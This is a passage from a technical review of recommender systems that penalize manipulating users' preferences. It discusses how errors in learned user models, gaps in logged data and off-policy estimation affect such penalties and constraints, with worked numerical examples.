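Measured accuracy can still fall, because the penalty keeps users at preferences that make their choices harder to predict. Given an even mixture of the 36 types of content, a simulated user at 270° picks their favourite type about 13% of the time, and a user at 80° about 6%. Even a model that knew both users' preferences exactly could not predict their choices more often than this. A platform that judged recommenders by how often they predict the next click would therefore rate the penalized one lower, although its model of users is the same.

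Kalimeris and colleagues' model has a similar pattern. If the system gives an item a score of 0.5, it predicts a 62% chance that the user will like it, but under their drift rule the true chance for a moderately sensitive user is 79%. At a score of 2, the prediction is 88% and the true chance is only about half a percentage point higher, so predictions become accurate as the user's preferences become extreme. Kalimeris and colleagues found that updating the estimate more slowly reduces the narrowing of recommendations, but slower updates also leave the system using the 62% figure for longer.

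Losing accuracy in this way need not reduce engagement much. In the model in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, people watch a title if its value to them, plus a bonus when the service recommends it, is above zero. A less precise recommender more often recommends a popular title instead of the one that suits the viewer best. In a hypothetical group of 100 people with niche tastes, 60 would watch their favourite title anyway, 25 would watch it only if recommended, and 15 would never watch it. The last two groups would not watch the popular title even if it were recommended. If the service recommends the favourite title 60% of the time, 75 people watch something. If precision falls by a third, to 40%, 70 people do, a loss of about 7%.

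## What happens when the model of users is wrong

The shift penalty compares preferences that logs don't contain, so it is only as accurate as the user model that predicts them. That model can be wrong in three ways. The designer may assume the wrong choice model, the network may learn the wrong pattern of preference change, or a new policy may produce histories unlike any in the log, so the network has to extrapolate.

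### Assuming the wrong choice model

Carroll and colleagues tested a wrong choice model by training the networks with a profile of β, the consistency parameter, that differed from the one the simulated users followed. Predictions of the users' next preferences stayed close to those of exact inference, and estimates of initial preferences were affected even less. The results got worse when they made the profile less accurate.

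The altered profile kept the logit form, so the networks had the right formula with the wrong numbers. Real users may follow a different formula. Carroll and colleagues also didn't train a penalized policy with a wrong choice model, so this test doesn't show how the error would change what the recommender learns to do.

A wrong model of users could weaken the penalty. Suppose a user's taste stays at 80°, where β is 1, but the designer assumes that β is 4 everywhere. The user's choices from an evenly mixed slate have an average engagement of 0.45, while the assumed choice model predicts 0.86 for anyone with a definite taste. The network can account for the lower engagement by spreading its belief about the user's taste around 80°, with a standard deviation of about 66°. Averaging over this belief gives a preference vector only half as long as that of a definite taste. If the error blurs the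 current and reference preferences equally, the measured distance for any given item roughly halves, and so does the penalty.

The opposite mistake is easier to notice, because the network will predict choices badly whatever it learns. If the designer assumes that β is 1 and the user's true value is 4, the predicted average is 0.45 even when the belief puts all its probability on the user's actual taste, while the average in the log is 0.86.

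A platform can check its predictions of users' choices but not of their preferences. Carroll and colleagues found that the loss on held-out choices fell as the choice model came closer to the truth, so a designer could try several choice models and keep the one that predicts best. This check may miss errors in the choice model that a more uncertain belief about preferences can compensate for. In Krause and Oosterhuis's synthetic data, the wrong choice model predicted choices as accurately as the right one, though loss is more sensitive than accuracy and might have distinguished them.

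### Training and scoring with the learned model

The policies in the previous section learned directly from the simulated users, but no platform could safely train this way on real users. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the long-horizon training with the learned user model in place of the users. They scored every policy twice, once with the simulator's real user dynamics and once with the learned model. The totals below sum the same three scores as in the previous section.

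| Policy | Total, true dynamics | Total, estimated | Distance from natural shift, true | Distance from natural shift, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| No penalty, trained on learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalty, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Penalty, trained on learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

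The penalty still worked well when the policy trained on a learned model of users. A penalized policy trained only on that model scored 15.52 with real dynamics, just 0.53 less than one trained on the users themselves. Without the penalty, training on the learned model reduced engagement from 7.49 to 6.40, and the policy still moved users about as far from the references.

The estimated scores are less reassuring. The largest error, 3.81, favours the unpenalized policy trained on the learned model, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the score under natural shift. The model estimated that score at 1.48, but the true value was −1.83, so the policy looked closer to natural shift than it was. As a result, the model understated the benefit of the penalty by about a third.

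Carroll and colleagues' estimates correctly rank policies with the penalty against those without it, which is the comparison they care about most. But the estimates reverse the order of the two penalized policies, although the paper says they preserve the ordering. With true dynamics, the policy trained on real users does better, by 16.05 to 15.52, while in the estimate it does worse, by 14.87 to 15.15. Both differences are at least twice the sampling error. A designer using the estimates to choose between these two policies would have picked the wrong one, which was trained on the same user model that produced the estimates.

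### Why optimization ends up on the errors

Training searches many policies for the one with the highest estimated score, and an estimate can be high because the policy is good or because the model of users overrates it. Suppose 100 policies are all truly worth 10, and the model misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 12.5, but that policy will still be worth 10 when deployed. Reinforcement learning makes this worse than comparing finished policies would, because it raises the probability of any slate that did better than expected in simulation. It can therefore follow an error step by step into regions where the model has seen little data.

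Underestimating the distance from natural shift has the same effect as lowering the penalty weight. For the unpenalized policy trained on true users, the distance estimated with the learned model was 41% of the true distance, so a penalty weight of one third would have had the same effect on that policy as a weight of about 0.14. In the earlier example of a user moved from 80° to 270°, the recommender still scored higher by causing the shift at any weight below about 0.24. But a penalty can still work despite large errors in the estimated distance, as long as the right policy still scores highest, as it did here.

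A hard limit depends on the estimated distance itself. With a limit of 4 on the distance from natural shift, that same policy would have appeared to comply, though its true distance was more than twice the limit. Small errors can also let violations through when the search covers many policies. Suppose 20 policies each have a true distance of 2.5, the limit is 2, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each policy has a 16% chance of appearing to comply, so the chance that at least one does is about 97%. Since larger shifts tend to earn more engagement, the search will often choose a policy that only appears to comply. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) points out more generally that a policy that meets its constraints in training may easily violate them if the real environment is different.

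### Histories that the log doesn't contain

The log that Carroll and colleagues generated made the method's task easier. About 40% of its slates were the even mixture that defines natural shift, so the network had plenty of direct evidence about the reference. The logging policy could also show all six slates available to the trained policies, so a new policy could differ from the logged data only by showing those slates in a new order.

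An unpenalized long-horizon policy probably produced histories unlike those in the training data, because it gains by pushing users the same way for many steps. If the logging policy drew its concentrated slates independently, the chance that ten in a row centred within 30° of any given direction was less than one in ten million, so it is very unlikely that any of the 7,500 training histories contained such a run. A penalized policy stays nearer to the reference, where there is more data. This may be why the estimates were worst for the policies that were most important to detect.

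In *Recommendation World Models for Future-State Control*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well predictions of user responses carry over to unfamiliar policies. They trained a simple linear model to predict how users in a short-video simulator would respond, with and without information about the slate shown. Adding this information cut the prediction error by 46% on new runs of familiar policies, but by only 20% on policies held out of training. Random forests, a more flexible method, got worse on the held-out policies. Carroll and colleagues held out users rather than policies when they computed their losses, which is the easier test. A platform with logs from five past recommenders could train a model on four and test its predictions of choices under the fifth.

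### When behaviour changes and tastes don't

A model can predict users' choices well and still infer the wrong tastes from them if something other than taste has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large field experiment that went wrong. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The boost changed at most one of the about 400 videos the average user gets in a day.

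Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, compared with the control group, and total use rose by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it. The system learned from users' new responses to the boosted videos, and the feed stayed different afterwards. Share of recommendations rose most for categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content. Treated users also watched a larger share of what they received in almost every category, which Luo and colleagues attribute to better matching within categories. There was no change for live streams, which the boosted feed ranking does not select.

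Users' tastes may stay the same while the platform's knowledge of them improves. A user model that describes videos only by category would mistake this for a preference shift. When a football fan starts to receive better football videos and watches more of them, such a model can explain the increase only by a stronger taste for football. Training with a shift penalty would then penalize the recommender for serving the fan well.

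The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the experiment didn't measure tastes. Luo and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule out a general increase in people's attachment to the platform. Celebrity content gained only 0.58% in share over the following eight weeks, against 3.89% for games, which is odd if the system had mainly discovered a liking for celebrities. The share of celebrity content rose most among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, as their theory predicts, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

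People may also change how they click to protect their opinions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, cite surveys in which users adapt their choices to the recommender, and build a mathematical model of such a user. In the model, a recommendation directly moves the user's opinion only if they click. Whenever the opinion has drifted too far from its starting point, the user divides their probability of clicking by a fixed factor. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that this probability falls to zero if the recommendations and the neighbours' opinions are far enough from the user's initial opinion. They support these results with simulations, not observations of real users.

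Suppose such a user starts at 0, the system always recommends content at 1, and each click moves the user's opinion to a weighted average of their original opinion (40%), their current opinion (30%) and the recommended content (30%). The user halves their rate of clicking whenever a click leaves their opinion 0.2 or more from where it started. Every click takes them to 0.3 or beyond, so after five clicks they click on one item in 32, and between clicks their opinion falls back towards 0. Fitting a fixed choice model to these clicks would suggest a growing dislike of the content, although the user's opinion is almost where it started and only the rule for clicking has changed. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users can't cut back their clicking in this way because they have to choose something from every slate.

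### More varied logs

The most direct remedy for thin data is to collect more of the right kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that learning about a new policy from old logs usually requires the old policy to have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. It also reports a live test in which a recommender chose more randomly for 5% of its traffic, which raised watch time by 0.07% with the amount of data held equal. A platform that counts 0.1% as significant, as Kuaishou does, might not randomize for that gain alone. The data would be more useful for a shift penalty, because giving a group of users random slates for months would show how a population's choices develop under the reference policy.

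When the log rarely covers an action, designers can combine the log with a user model. Suppose the new policy always shows gardening videos, which the old one showed one time in ten, and the model predicts that half of them will get a click. Of 100 logged recommendations, ten were gardening videos, and users clicked on three where the model predicted five. Each of the ten counts as ten recommendations under the new policy, so the correction is 10 × (3 − 5)/100, or −0.2, and the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.3. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) found that a combined estimate came closer to the scale of the logged returns than either the weighted log or the model alone. This suggests the combined estimate is plausible but doesn't prove it accurate, because the new policy's true return may differ from the logged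 returns.

The correction needs an observed outcome to compare with the prediction. It can therefore fix errors in the engagement term of a penalized reward, which depends on clicks, but not in the distance term, which depends on hidden preferences.

### Adjusting to clicks without a model of preference change

Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoid predicting how opinions develop. Their recommender uses online feedback optimization, a technique from control engineering that steers a system by measuring its responses while it runs. It repeats five steps:

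1. Show each user content with a fixed stance for 60 time steps, so that opinions can settle.
2. Estimate each user's opinion with a neural network, from their click rate and the stances shown.
3. Update an estimate of how far each user's settled opinion moves when the stance shown to any user changes. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, does this.
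4. Use a second neural network to estimate how click rates would respond to small changes in stance and opinion.
5. Move every stance a small step in the direction that improves the balance of clicks and polarization.

The third step lets the recommender account for friends' influence on each other without data on who those friends are. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' simulations with 15 users, the full method produced about 1.3% more engagement and about 9.3% less polarization than a version that treats users as isolated. It ended slightly further from the optimum than versions given the users' opinions or their clicking behavior.

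The method still depends on learned models, although none of them describes how opinions change over time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained the two neural networks on 500 trials in which users received content with a random stance for 100 steps and then reported their opinions. Their error bound doesn't shrink to zero however long the system runs, because the networks' errors remain. If users later changed how they click, as in the model of reactive users, the opinion estimates would become wrong in the same way that a fixed choice model would.

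Scale is also an obstacle. The system has to track 225 responses with 15 users, and would have to track a trillion with a million users. The simulation ran for 25,000 steps, enough for about 416 updates. If opinions took a month to settle, the same number of updates would take 35 years.

User feedback also can't supply the reference for a shift penalty. The reference is natural shift, or how people's preferences would have changed with other slates, and feedback only shows how they respond to the slates they receive. Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't need this reference because they penalize distance from neutral.

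### Caution about unfamiliar slates

Methods that train on logged data often use pessimism, lowering the estimated value of actions that are rare in the log. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) lists several such methods. *DARLR* (2025) points out that they usually fix both the user model and the uncertainty penalties before the recommender starts to learn, so errors in either persist. *DARLR* instead revises its estimates during training, using data from selected reference users. Pessimism can work against limiting preference shift because it keeps the recommender close to what the old system did. If the old system polarized people, pessimism favors the slates that polarize them.

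Xu and colleagues' system starts from a trusted slate, the one an existing recommender would show, and looks for nearby alternatives that would move the user's future viewing towards a chosen mixture of content. It shows an alternative only if the predicted gain is large enough, the predicted loss of relevance is small enough and, in the version for logged data, a separate estimate of the risk of failure is low. Otherwise it shows the original slate.

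On logs of film ratings, with one of the twelve recommenders tested, an aggressive rule moved the recommended mixture 0.051 closer to what users later watched, but 12.5% of its changes failed a check on relevance or on the mixture. The cautious rule moved it 0.046 closer, and only 3.5% of its changes failed. The slightly smaller improvement seems worth accepting for the lower failure rate.

In the simulator, caution hurt performance much more. The system attempted four of seven targets and succeeded in all four, but on average it came only 8% closer to the target than the original slates did. A rival method came 85% closer and lost only 0.2% of clicks. A designer could apply the same rule to preference shift by reverting to the reference policy whenever the user model is unsure how far a slate would move someone. Random slates would perform poorly as a fallback, so a chronological feed or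 an older recommender would probably work better.

### Limits that hold under several models

For a hard limit, the designer can train several user models that fit the log about equally well, say with different choice models, and require the policy to respect the limit under all of them:

max over models *m* of *Dₘ*(π) ≤ *d*

In the earlier example of 20 policies with a true distance of 2.5 and a limit of 2, there is a 97% chance that at least one policy appears to comply under a single model. If policies must comply under all five of a set of models with independent errors, that chance falls to about 0.2%. But a harmless policy with a true distance of 1.5 then passes only 42% of the time, down from 84% with one model.

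Sun and colleagues similarly train for the worst case. Their algorithm, robust constrained policy optimization, has guarantees on the worst-case reward and constraint violation at every update, and they report that it works on a set of constrained reinforcement learning tasks. Uncertainty about the model also complicates the multiplier method from the section on constraints. That method relies on strong duality, which means that the problem with the best multiplier has the same optimum as the problem with the constraint. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) develops a training method for uncertain environments that doesn't need this property.

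The arithmetic above overstates how independent the models' errors are. Five networks trained on the same log have the same gaps in their data, and if no user in the log received ten similar slates in a row, all five may underestimate the effect of such a run. Adding models protects against errors on which they disagree, but an error they all share will still pass the worst-case test, and only new data from users can expose it.
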